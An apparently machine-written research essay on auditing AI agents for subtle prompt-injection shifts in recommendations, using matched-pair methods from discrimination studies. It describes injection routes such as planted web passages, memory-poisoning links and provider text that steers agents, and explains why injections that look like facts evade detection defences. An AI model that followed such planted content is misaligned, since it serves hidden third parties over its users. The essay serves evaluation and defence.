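# Detecting subtle prompt-injection effects on AI agents' recommendations with paired audits

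## Prompt injection, recommending agents and the limits of canary tests

Indirect prompt injection is content planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, email, shared document or tool output, to influence a decision that the content's source has no authority to make. Security researchers have mostly worried about injections that make an agent do something plainly wrong, such as forwarding a private file to a stranger. An injection can also change which option the agent recommends while leaving the rest of the answer sound.

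Suppose a person asks an agent for good wireless earbuds. The agent searches the web, opens a few dozen reviews and product pages, and returns a ranked list with a sentence or two on each model. One of those pages contains a planted passage about one brand. The list is well organized and plausible, and every product on it exists and suits the request. But the passage has changed which pair ranks first, and the user can't tell this from the list.

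Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, built a laboratory version of this case from 40 earbud documents, one of them altered with planted text. The text made GPT models rank the brand in the top two more often and two Claude models rank it there less often. The Claude models never refused to answer. Paeng gave all the documents to a model in a single call and left tests on working agents to later research.

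### How planted text reaches a recommendation

An agent is a large language model (a program that generates text in response to text) connected to software that lets it act. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also requires an agent to keep track of its state over several turns, form and carry out plans, and change its surroundings through tools or by communicating with other agents. A tool is a function that the model can ask the software to run, such as a web search, a database query or a payment.

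An agent works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into steps. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may then fetch relevant documents from a store of outside knowledge (retrieval). The model reasons about what to do next and writes a tool call, the software executes the call, and the result is added to the text the model works from in the next round. All the text in front of the model at a given moment is its context. Many agents also have a memory, text that the software saves from one session and adds to the context of a later one.

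Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and web pages written by strangers as one long sequence. A conventional program can take its commands and data through separate channels. Developers put separators between the parts of a model's input, but as Wang and colleagues explain, the model still processes the whole as continuous text, so it can treat a sentence in a retrieved page as an instruction from the developer or user.

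People use agents to get answers informed by documents, so telling an agent to ignore everything it finds in them would not work. A user may even ask an agent to follow the setup steps in a file. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an injection by its source's lack of authority over the decision, regardless of its wording.

An agent that saves a planted claim to memory may draw on it days later, when the page that carried it is no longer in the context. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "memory contamination" for saved preferences or facts that already contain malicious rules or falsehoods when a new task begins.

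### How often people try it

Companies already try to influence recommendations in this way. In February 2026 Microsoft reported at least 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Its security researchers had collected them over 60 days from AI-related links in email traffic. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, asking it to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning. All the companies were real businesses, and freely available software for making such buttons was advertised as a way to get more citations in AI answers.

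The route differs slightly from the earbud case because the text arrives as though the user had typed it. Microsoft lists hidden text in documents and web pages as another way to get text into memory, but all the cases it counted used links.

Those cases were attempts, and Microsoft did not measure whether any assistant went on to recommend any of the 31 companies more often. Its report describes a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud vendor after clicking such a link, but the example is fictional. Microsoft noted that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It did not say how many links it had examined, so the 50 prompts cannot be turned into a rate.

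A later study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two further sources, which scan internet-facing servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections. Most had nothing to do with recommendations. The largest group was meant to make an AI system produce garbage, and many others were meant to keep crawlers from reusing content. About a tenth (1,521) were aimed at reputation and were meant to promote a product, obtain a citation or a positive review, or, in 48 instances, push a job candidate.

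These figures are probably too low for subtler injections. Khodayari and colleagues matched pages against 3,963 set phrases, largely variations on telling a model to disregard its instructions, and then reviewed the matches by hand. A passage that promotes a brand in the ordinary language of a product review contains none of those phrases, so the search would have missed it. The finding that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task outright must also be partly due to this method.

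The same team tried injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Compliance was highest, at 8%, when smaller models read plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept the markup that shows its structure. The models were asked to summarize a page, not to choose between options, so the low rates are weak evidence about how injections affect rankings.

Google has also scanned Common Crawl for known injection patterns, using its Gemini model to sort the matches and people to check the result. Some of the injections promoted a business, but Google did not publish how many. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Google reported a 32% rise in "malicious" injections, which aim to steal data or destroy files. That is a separate category, so the rise is not evidence that promotional injections are increasing at the same rate.

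### What an attack success rate counts

Most controlled tests of whether injections work rely on a canary, a conspicuous sign, chosen in advance, whose appearance shows that an injection worked. It can be a string of characters, a particular tool call or a forbidden action. The evaluator plants text instructing the agent to produce the sign, runs the agent on an ordinary task and checks whether the sign appears. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it does.

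Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, set this out formally. In one of their tests the model has to summarize a document that also contains an instruction to emit a marker. The score $V$ for a run is 1 if the exact marker appears in the output and 0 if it does not. Each attacked run has a partner in which the document is harmless, and the quantity they report is a difference of averages:

$$\text{advantage} = \overline{V}_{\text{attacked}} - \overline{V}_{\text{harmless}}$$

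The second term removes any markers the model would have produced anyway. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that while a marker in the output proves that something got through, a missing marker is much weaker evidence that nothing did, since the model may have leaked the same information in other words.

Widely used benchmarks follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues compare five of them. AgentDojo and ASB check the state of a simulated environment after the run, InjecAgent checks which function the agent called, and OpenPI looks for a matching string. Only BIPIA has a second language model judge the response. Wang and colleagues expect the yes-or-no checks in the other four to miss many real successes.

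Canary tests are still useful because they need little interpretation and let evaluators score each attempt on its own evidence, which helps when there are hundreds of thousands of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and met set criteria for concealment. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and the success rate per model ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

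Tests can mismeasure even a clearly defined event. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 21.7% when the scorer counts any use of the attacker's chosen tool as a success, but 1.2% for the same runs when the scorer also checks what the agent did with the tool. A separate software fault removed 91% of the planted texts before the agent saw them, and the evaluation still counted the removed texts as attacks.

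Better software would fix errors of that kind, but it would not help with an injected shift, which is a change that an indirect prompt injection causes in what an agent recommends, stresses or omits. Suppose a planted passage raises the share of runs in which a brand makes the top two from 30% to 50%. No marker appears and the agent calls no forbidden tool, so the attack success rate is zero with or without the passage. The rate is also zero if a passage makes an agent dwell on the sound quality of a pair of earbuds or leave out their recall notice, because the agent is still recommending earbuds, as the user asked.

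Recent benchmarks partly address this problem. Zhang and colleagues test attacks that corrupt the task an agent is already doing, whereas they observe that earlier benchmarks mostly plant instructions that redirect the agent to a new task. A defence that checks tool calls against a policy barely helped, reducing the attack success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%. The agent was generally using a tool the task called for, but with a wrong value.

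*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts canary-style injections with subtler ones, using the example of an assistant that must write a workshop announcement from planning notes. A canary-style injection tells the assistant to drop the job and print HACKED, while a subtler one asks for the announcement as planned but with the starting time moved from 10 to 11 a.m. Resistance to the first kind of attack is a poor guide to resistance to the second. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, succeeded within three attempts on 3.2% of the language tasks when the target was fixed and unrelated to the task, and on 36.7% when the target was an answer that looked right but contained an error.

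The altered starting time is still easier to catch than a reordered list of earbuds, because the notes record when the workshop begins but no document records which earbuds should come first. Several orders are defensible, and an injection may only replace one with another. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) nonetheless points to work on preference manipulation that evaluates changes in recommendation or ranking. Measuring a change in ranking requires another ranking for comparison.

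### The answer nobody sees

It is difficult to show that a planted passage moved a product to first place, because this requires comparing the agent's ranking with the one it would have given without the passage. The user sees only the actual ranking, and the other does not exist unless someone runs the agent again with the passage removed.

Studying the first answer more closely does not make up for this. Li and colleagues replace the single success score with three, for whether the outcome was safe, whether the agent recognized the attack and whether it completed the task. This is an improvement because an agent can avoid harm without noticing the attack. But an agent that completes the task, harms nothing and ranks the wrong earbuds first could still score well on outcome and task. Microsoft advises users who find a recommendation suspicious to ask the assistant for its reasons and references.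 The reply may reveal a dubious source, but it may equally list true statements about battery life and price that would still be true if the product had ranked third.

Producing the missing answer once is not enough either, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, and the same request over the same documents can yield a different list each time. With no planted text, one of Paeng's models put the target brand in its top two in about half of 50 runs. If an evaluator had run that model once with the passage and once without, the two lists could easily have differed by chance alone.

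Social scientists faced a similar problem when they tried to detect discrimination. An employer can nearly always give a respectable reason for rejecting an applicant, and the rejection letter does not show how an otherwise identical applicant would have fared. To address this, researchers used audit studies, field experiments in which trained testers, matched except for one trait, approach the same decision-maker. A correspondence study is an audit study that uses written applications instead of live testers, so that two résumés can differ only in the name at the top, for example.

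An evaluator can replace the employer with an agent and the trait with a planted passage, and can repeat the experiment far more often than any employer would tolerate. The first question is whether these comparisons can reliably detect a shift in recommendations that the injection causes but no single answer would reveal. The second is how much anyone could infer from a detected difference about agents in ordinary use, or about a web page whose author and purpose are unknown.

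## Which influences count as an injected shift

Running an agent with and without a passage can show that the passage changed a recommendation, but most useful pages would also change recommendations. If a laboratory publishes measurements showing that one pair of earbuds has better battery life, an agent should move that pair up its list. To call a change an injected shift, an evaluator also has to explain why the influence behind it was illegitimate.

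### Evidence, marketing, misinformation and injection

The laboratory's measurement is relevant evidence because it bears on what the user wants to know and the laboratory is in a position to know it. A manufacturer that praises the "effortless sound" of its own earbuds is doing ordinary marketing, which a sensible reader discounts because the manufacturer is openly speaking for itself. If the manufacturer advertises ten hours of battery life when its own tests found six, it is making a false claim on a subject where it is entitled to speak. But if it plants a passage designed to make any agent rank its brand first, that is an indirect prompt injection, because it is trying to decide a ranking that nobody asked it to decide.

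False specifications and injections can both mislead an agent, but Zhang and colleagues distinguish between them. They call a false claim misinformation when its source has authority over the subject, and note that detecting it ordinarily takes independent evidence. If a manufacturer's page misstates a product's battery life, an agent can't tell from that page that the battery lasts six hours. But an agent may already have enough information to object to an injection, because it can see whose page the passage is on and what the user asked for.

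### Authority over a decision

For their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues turned the idea of authority into three conditions. A case is an indirect prompt injection when:

1. an attacker controls content that the agent meets during its ordinary task, and writes it from what someone in the attacker's role would know or simply makes it up;
2. the user's request fixes the decision under attack, or names a record or procedure that settles it, and the attacker wants a different result;
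3. accepting the content would produce a harmful outcome that the evaluator has defined in advance.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the marketplace's order record, which authorizes $899.99. The buyer submits evidence about the damage and uses it to claim a refund of $1,074.99. This claim is an injection because the buyer is allowed to describe the damage but not to decide the amount.

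Whether an influence counts as an injected shift can depend on what the user asks. If the user asks only what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund, the buyer is the right source, and a false story about the damage is misinformation rather than an injected shift. In this sense, a source can have authority for one decision and not for another.

Zhang and colleagues start from a basic definition under which any influence from a source without authority is an attack. This is much broader than the three conditions. Taken literally, it covers every advertisement, since no manufacturer is authorized to decide what a stranger buys. The second condition narrows it by requiring that the attacker want something that conflicts with a result the user has already provided for. An advertisement for earbuds that suit the user well doesn't meet this condition because it involves no such conflict.

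That condition also leaves out the planted earbud passage, because there is no record that settles which earbuds should come first. Zhang and colleagues accept that cases without a stated boundary may still be prompt injection, though the benchmark excludes them. Context can show that a source has overstepped, but an agent may be unable to check that context when it has to decide.

An evaluator who audits open-ended recommendations therefore has to decide which influences are acceptable. One reasonable boundary lets sources report facts and give opinions on what they know, but leaves the agent to compare the options on the user's behalf. A manufacturer could then praise its own earbuds as much as it liked, but could not announce that a rival had left the market or make up a retailer's rule for agents. The boundary is less clear when a manufacturer argues that noise cancelling matters more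 than battery life. That is probably still marketing, since the agent can still weigh the argument against what the user asked for.

### Attacks that look like facts

Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases in three simulated settings: a company's internal assistant, a maintenance bot for an open-source software project, and an agent that settles marketplace disputes. Within each case, they varied only which of the agent's beliefs the attack text was meant to change, keeping the task, the attacker, the position of the text and the harmful outcome the same. Each combination of case and targeted belief had up to three independently written texts, for a total of 1,343 single-target attacks. Each case also had one attack that combined several targets.

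The tests covered five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the differences between kinds of attack are more informative than the overall rates. The table gives average success rates for single-target attacks, first with no defence and then with a language model that detects and removes suspicious text from tool results.

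| Target of the text | What the buyer does in the refund case | No defence | Detection and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Asks outright for the larger sum | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Decision rule | Cites an invented refund policy | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | Warns of trouble if the refund is smaller | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | Claims the system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
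| Observations | Claims the recorded figure leaves something out | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| State | Misreports the authorized total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The defence works well against text that asks for something but much less well against text that seems to report something. In a closer analysis of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78% to 85% of attacks on the objective but only 26% to 34% of those on observations and state. When observation and state attacks got through, the agents followed them about as often as they did with no defence. To test whether the attacks' original wording explained the gap, Zhang and colleagues rewrote them to evade a detector, and the gap persisted.

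Injected shifts in recommendations are likely to depend on the kind of text this defence misses. For example, a passage that misstates how to read a rival's test scores looks much like the rest of a product page.

When GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly resisted an attack in the benchmark, they cited the source the user had designated as authoritative about 99% of the time. They identified the text as manipulation in only 18.0% and 43.4% of cases, respectively. The models seem to have relied mostly on knowing which source to trust, which a user who asks for good earbuds has not specified.

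These attacks are subtler than canary tests, but Zhang and colleagues still score outcomes they define in advance. In 52 cases the harm is a discrete value or action, such as an amount, a recipient or a denied refund. In the other 38 it is in text the agent writes, and a language model answers one yes-or-no question about the relevant passage. Human annotators agreed with 97.2% of the automatic scores they checked, so the scoring is reliable for the outcomes it covers. But an agent that refunded exactly $899.99 while describing the buyer's complaint more sympathetically would count as unaffected.

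### Badges, reviews, rankers and providers

Whether a "best seller" badge counts as an injection depends on who put it there and what the user asked for. A retailer knows its own sales, so its badge is evidence of popularity, or misinformation if the retailer made it up. If a seller types the same words into a listing without the sales to match, the retailer's records can show that the claim is false. The claim is an injection if the user asked for the retailer's best-selling earbuds, because the seller is trying to override those records. If the user asked for comfortable earbuds, the claim is dishonest marketing, however much it affects the agent's recommendation.

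A true but selective review is easier to classify. Suppose a reviewer praises the fit and battery of a pair of earbuds but never mentions the poor microphone. Removing the review might drop the earbuds several places in the agent's ranking. Reviewers are entitled to report their experience, and no review includes everything, so the drop measures the influence of one-sided evidence rather than injection. The review is harder to classify if the reviewer is secretly the seller. The agent may then give it more weight than it would give a seller's page, but the seller has not obviously tried to decide the ranking for the agent. An evaluator could defend calling this either deceptive marketing or injection, and should choose before seeing the results.

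A search ranker can shift an agent's recommendation without injecting any text, by selecting which existing posts the agent sees. Usman (2026) tested this in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* with a pool of 100 posts about remote work, written by a language model and spread evenly from strongly pro-office to strongly pro-remote. Agents read 50 posts and then chose a company policy. The small model Llama 3.2-3B recommended a remote-first policy in all 50 runs when the selection was balanced or mostly pro-remote, but switched to a hybrid policy in 34 of 50 when it was mostly pro-office. Reordering the same 50 posts made no clear difference, so the shift came from which posts the agent saw.

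Susceptibility varied widely. Gemma 4-e4b chose the hybrid policy in all 300 of its runs, whatever it read. In a separate study of three agents OpenAI had deployed under the Codex name, no single effect of a long one-sided selection remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

None of Usman's posts contained an instruction, so a filter would have found nothing to remove. Usman points out that agents are meant to change their minds on relevant evidence, and sees the danger in an agent or developer treating a biased selection as representative. Biased selection can be as harmful as an injection, but it falls outside the definition because the ranker's operator plants no content. An audit can measure its effect, but the result should not be called an injected shift.

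If a company builds an assistant and tells it, in the developer's instructions, to prefer the company's own products, no outsider has injected anything. The user may have good reason to object, but the complaint is about a conflict of interest. The case is different when a company publishes a product page for other people's agents to read, because permission to publish content about a product "does not imply authority to direct the user's agent" (*Who Is Your Agent Serving?*).

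In that work's experiment, each task offered three candidates with fixed public descriptions, and the provider could change only some additional text attached to its own candidate. The added text changed no facts about the candidates. It steered the agent towards the provider's candidate, towards reasons drawn from what the agent knew about the user, and towards offers of follow-up help. With GPT-5 as the assistant, users simulated by language models chose the provider's candidate more often in all 18 combinations of agent environment and user model, with average gains of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. In a third of the tasks, the provider's candidate was weaker than its rivals on quality and cost. Because the facts stayed the same, better evidence about the product can't explain the gain. This is a clear case of injection, even though the agent may have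 told the user nothing false.

### Kohler-Hausmann's objection to audit studies

Classifying any of these cases requires a judgment about authority, which cannot be made from measured differences alone. Scholars of discrimination have had a similar debate about audit studies. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) objects to the common view that such studies detect discrimination by isolating the effect of race.

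1. On the common view, discrimination is the difference that race makes to an outcome when everything else about two applicants is the same.
2. To measure that difference, a researcher must be able to change an applicant's race and leave the rest of the applicant unchanged.
3. Race is a social category, built up over centuries through slavery, segregation and other institutions, and it affects what the rest of an application means. American cities have large differences in average school quality between Black and white neighbourhoods, so an employer may read the same high school diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. Two applicants with identical papers are then not identical apart from race.
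4. A researcher could escape this by treating race as a mere physical sign, such as skin colour. But then a preference about race would be like a dislike of freckles, and it would be hard to explain why the law should care about one and not the other.
5. Discrimination is a "thick" ethical concept, a term she takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams for words that describe an action and judge it at once. To apply it, one needs an account of what the social category is and a view of what its members are owed. The difference between two outcomes provides neither.

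The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes around New York. A shop worker gives him a free newspaper. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that he would have had to pay without the make-up. She thinks this alone does not make the act discriminatory, because the same could be true if the shop worker just had some odd private preference. People recognize discrimination here because they know what being Black or white means in the United States.

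She does not want researchers to give up audit studies. She thinks they can provide good evidence of discrimination because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. Where people don't share that belief, the same design proves little. If a man and a woman go to job interviews in identical skirts and only the woman gets an offer, whether this is discrimination depends on what one thinks employers are entitled to expect people to wear.

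Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, develop the point about matching. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a Black and a white defendant, neither of whom has been in trouble before. If the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, the Black defendant's clean record is more surprising, so matching the files on paper makes them differ in another respect. Researchers must therefore choose which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is a moral choice, even when researchers present it as a technical matter of removing confounders (other factors that could explain the difference). They still think empirical tests are possible if researchers state and defend the assumptions behind that choice.

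### Changing a signal, or changing a level

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that a résumé study only needs to change a signal of race, the name, and not anyone's race. The study changes the name to what it would probably be if the applicant belonged to another group. He compares this to asking whether buyers pay more for a painting because it is authentic. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original, but can change whether the painting is labeled authentic and compare buyers' offers. The test works because such labels are usually accurate outside the experiment.

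Weinberger agrees that a counterfactual test can't show which categories deserve protection. But he argues that once a society has chosen those categories, it can hardly do without such tests, because a claim of discrimination is much weaker if the person would have been treated the same anyway. He also accepts that the method has limits. When academics restaged the first 2016 presidential debate with the candidates' genders swapped, the actors copied the original words and gestures, and many spectators disliked how much the male "Clinton" smiled. Perhaps a fair comparison required him to smile less. But if every gesture means something different in a man, there is no obvious end to the adjustments, and the effect of gender alone no longer has a clear meaning.

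Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, doubt that names and schools are merely signals of race. On the view that Kohler-Hausmann defends, names and schools partly make up race. This is a problem for an ordinary causal model, which requires that one can change each variable separately. They therefore use two models at different levels of detail. They give the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. One can't change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, but it still makes sense to say that redness causes the pecking, since crimson and scarlet have the same effect. Similarly, race can be a cause in the less detailed model, while names, schools and neighbourhoods make it up in the more detailed one.

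This works to the extent that different changes at the lower level have the same effect, a property called causal consistency. It may fail for résumés. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" and changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, both alter an applicant's likely race, but employers may react to them differently.

Mossé and colleagues, too, conclude that someone must still choose the right comparison on moral grounds. They cite a US Supreme Court case about a man whose employer fired him for being gay. The majority and the dissenters both accepted the facts and used a counterfactual test. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

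### When the trait is a passage

Much of this dispute does not apply when an audit tests planted text, because a passage, unlike race, can simply be edited out. The evaluator can then give the agent the same product page, rival products and user, without having to ask whether it is still the same page.

The passage may affect how the agent reads everything else. After several sentences on the importance of deep bass, the agent might treat a rival's neutral sound as a defect. In a study of race, this kind of influence makes it unclear what the researcher has held constant. In a prompt-injection audit, it is part of the result, because the evaluator wants to know the passage's total effect on the answer, including indirect effects.

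Deleting one passage measures the effect of that passage, which may not generalize to "promotional injection" as a category. Such injections can be worded in countless ways, and the wordings may differ in effect, just as the two changes to a résumé may. Using several independently written texts for each kind of attack, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives some protection against this problem.

The biased ranker is a still harder case because there is no passage to remove. The evaluator has to choose a different set of documents for comparison, perhaps one split evenly between the two sides or one that matches their shares of everything published on the subject. Any choice depends on a view of what a fair selection would be, so the evaluator again faces nearly the same problem of deciding what to hold equal.

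Kohler-Hausmann's last step, that a difference does not identify a wrong, applies fully to planted text. Suppose an evaluator deletes a true recall notice from a page about a pair of earbuds, and the pair rises from fifth place to first. In another audit, a planted passage lifts a different pair from fifth to first. The shifts are the same size, but in the first audit the agent had been using the notice as the user would have wanted. Distinguishing the two cases requires a rule about which influences are legitimate.

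Such a rule is easier to find here than in disputes about race, because an agent works for a user, who can say which source settles which question. If the user has not said, the evaluator must write the rule. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that discrimination researchers sort effects into those of race and those of other factors according to an unstated view of what is wrong. An evaluator could do the same by calling a shift injected because it is large or because it helps a disreputable brand. Writing the rule down before the first run would prevent that, though it would not guarantee agreement. Two annotators independently reviewed the 111 cases that Zhang and colleagues had originally designed. They agreed 92.8% of the time on whether the attacker controlled the content and 98.2% on whether accepting it would cause the harm, but 84.7% on whether the user's request settled the decision.

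## The matched pair: from fictitious job applicants to repeated agent runs

An evaluator can use a rule about authority to decide which influences would be illegitimate, but not to find out whether any of them changed a recommendation. For that, evaluators can borrow methods from audit studies, which discrimination researchers have been refining since the 1960s.

### Live testers

Employment records can't settle whether employers discriminate by race. Researchers can compare Black and white workers with similar schooling and experience, but employers see things about an applicant that no survey records. Any remaining gap could be due to those things, as Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) point out in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*

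British sociologists tried experiments instead. Riach and Rich, in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, trace the method to a 1968 work by Daniel, who used matched actors to test for racial discrimination in English housing and employment. In some British tests, three people, such as a Briton, a West Indian and a Greek, applied for the same job with equivalent histories. Researchers rotated the CVs among the testers so that no CV always went with the same group. The minority applicant applied first so that researchers would not mistake a job being filled between applications for discrimination against that applicant.

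American researchers later ran similar audit studies. In 1991 the Urban Institute, a research organization, found widespread unfavourable treatment of young Black men applying for entry-level jobs in Washington and Chicago, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hiring Study Finds Strong Anti-Black Bias*.

Critics doubted that anyone could match two people well enough. The Urban Institute matched its testers on traits such as age, height and weight, but interviewers also respond to qualities like warmth and confidence. The economists Heckman and Siegelman complained that researchers could not state their matching criteria in full.

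The testers also knew what the study was for. Neumark notes in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that the Urban Institute told its testers in training that discrimination was pervasive. Even an honest tester who expects to be turned down may seem guarded, and the employer may turn him down for that. Live testers were expensive too, so studies relied on a few pairs, and a single badly matched pair could determine the result.

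### Written applications

In 1969 Jowell and Prescott-Clarke replaced the testers with letters, which nobody's manner or expectations could alter once they were posted. An employer would have noticed two identical letters, so the researchers wrote different ones with equivalent qualifications and used each style equally often for both groups.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used such a correspondence study to test employers in Boston and Chicago. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, usually sending two stronger and two weaker ones per advertisement. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. They took the first names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those that people in Chicago did not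 readily associate with the expected race.

Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. An applicant with a white name therefore had to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15.

The gap is much harder to see at any one employer. White and Black applicants did equally well with about 88% of the advertisements, mostly because nobody got a call. White applicants did better with 8.4% and Black applicants with 3.5%. Some employers in each of those two groups may have been choosing more or less at random, so one comparison is weak evidence about any particular employer.

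*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a much larger experiment on 108 companies. The researchers applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, to average out the habits of individual managers and branches. They planned to send each job four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white name in each pair, and to wait a day or two between pairs to avoid making employers suspicious. They registered their analysis plan in advance.

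Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The estimated gap was 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.17. They also compared first names within each combination of race and sex and detected no differences in contact rates. This suggests that employers responded mainly to the race and sex a name conveyed, not to something peculiar to a few names.

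Objections remained even with written applications. Both experiments measured callbacks, not job offers, and Neumark addresses a further objection, that a difference in variability between two groups can produce a false gap.

### Two potential outcomes

Statisticians define the effect these experiments estimate in terms of potential outcomes, the results one case would have under each of two treatments. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) define these outcomes for a résumé study. Each application has two potential outcomes, one if it carries a white name and one if it carries a Black name, each coded 1 for a callback and 0 for none. If the two differ, the employer has discriminated in handling that application. But the researcher sees only the outcome for the name the application actually carried.

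The same notation works for a planted passage. Let $Y_i(1)$ be 1 if the agent would recommend the target earbuds in run $i$ with the passage present, and 0 if it would not. Let $Y_i(0)$ be the corresponding outcome without the passage. The effect on that run is

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

and no one can observe it, because each run has the passage or lacks it.

The average effect is easier to estimate. If chance decides which runs contain the passage ($Z=1$) and which do not ($Z=0$), the two sets of runs will be alike on average in every other respect. The difference between their observed averages then estimates the average effect:

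$$E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0] = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$$

Matching makes the estimate more precise. Some employers call no applicants back, whatever the name on the résumé, and in some tasks one pair of earbuds is so clearly the best that every run recommends it. Comparing outcomes within the same vacancy or task keeps differences between vacancies or tasks from obscuring the effect.

Suppose a passage raises an agent's chance of recommending a brand from 30% to 50%. If an evaluator runs the agent once with the passage and once without, the brand will appear only in the run with the passage 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7) and only in the run without it 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.3). The two runs will agree in the other half of cases. Over many such comparisons, the difference between 35% and 15% gives the true effect of 20 percentage points.

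An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. Kline and colleagues found almost no difference between men and women overall, yet some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Paeng's earbud passage helped the brand with GPT models and hurt it with two Claude models. An audit that pooled all those models might have found little effect, even though the passage affected most of them.

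### Putting a model in the employer's place

The parts of a hiring study correspond to those of an agent audit as follows:

| Hiring study | Agent audit |
|---|---|
| Employer | Agent, including its model, instructions and tools |
| Vacancy | Scenario: one user task with a fixed set of documents, tools and options |
| Application | Context that the agent works from |
| Name on the application | Passage under test |
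| Callback | Recommendation |
| Two applications that differ in the name | Matched pair: two runs of one scenario that differ only in the passage |

A run is one execution of the agent on one version of the scenario. The injected version contains the passage, and the comparison version contains whatever the evaluator put in its place.

The analogy is loose in one respect, because an employer weighs a fictitious applicant against real rivals whom the researcher never sees, whereas an agent's evaluator supplies all the earbuds and so has more control. A passage that lifts one brand into the top two must push another of the supplied brands out, so the evaluator can measure which brands lost as well as which gained.

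Researchers have already tested language models in the employer's role. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) wrote templates for 70 decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. They filled each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts. Claude 2.0 tended to favour women, non-binary people and non-white people, and to disfavour older people. The racial effect was smaller when the model had to infer race from a name.

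Tamkin and colleagues did not have to wait for callbacks, because they could read the probability that the model gave to the word "yes". Evaluators cannot do this with employers or with most agents. A ranked list that an agent produces after a dozen searches has no single probability attached to it, so the evaluator has to estimate one from repeated runs.

Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026) followed the design of Kline and colleagues more closely. It reported an audit of 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs per model. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the name. Each model played a hiring manager, saw one profile at a time and answered yes or no to a callback. Gao and colleagues set the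 temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero so that the same profile should always get the same answer.

Only discordant pairs, in which the two profiles get different answers, contribute to the gap. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the white-named profile gets a callback, $c$ the number in which only the Black-named one does, and $n$ the number of all pairs, then

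$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, this was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and seven significantly favoured Black names even after a correction for testing 14 models. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B.

The GPT-3.5-turbo gap is nearly equal to Kline and colleagues' published field estimate of 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues describe the gap as larger than the field estimate, which they give as 1.6 points. The similarity may be a coincidence, since GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of profiles while the real employers contacted about 24% of applicants.

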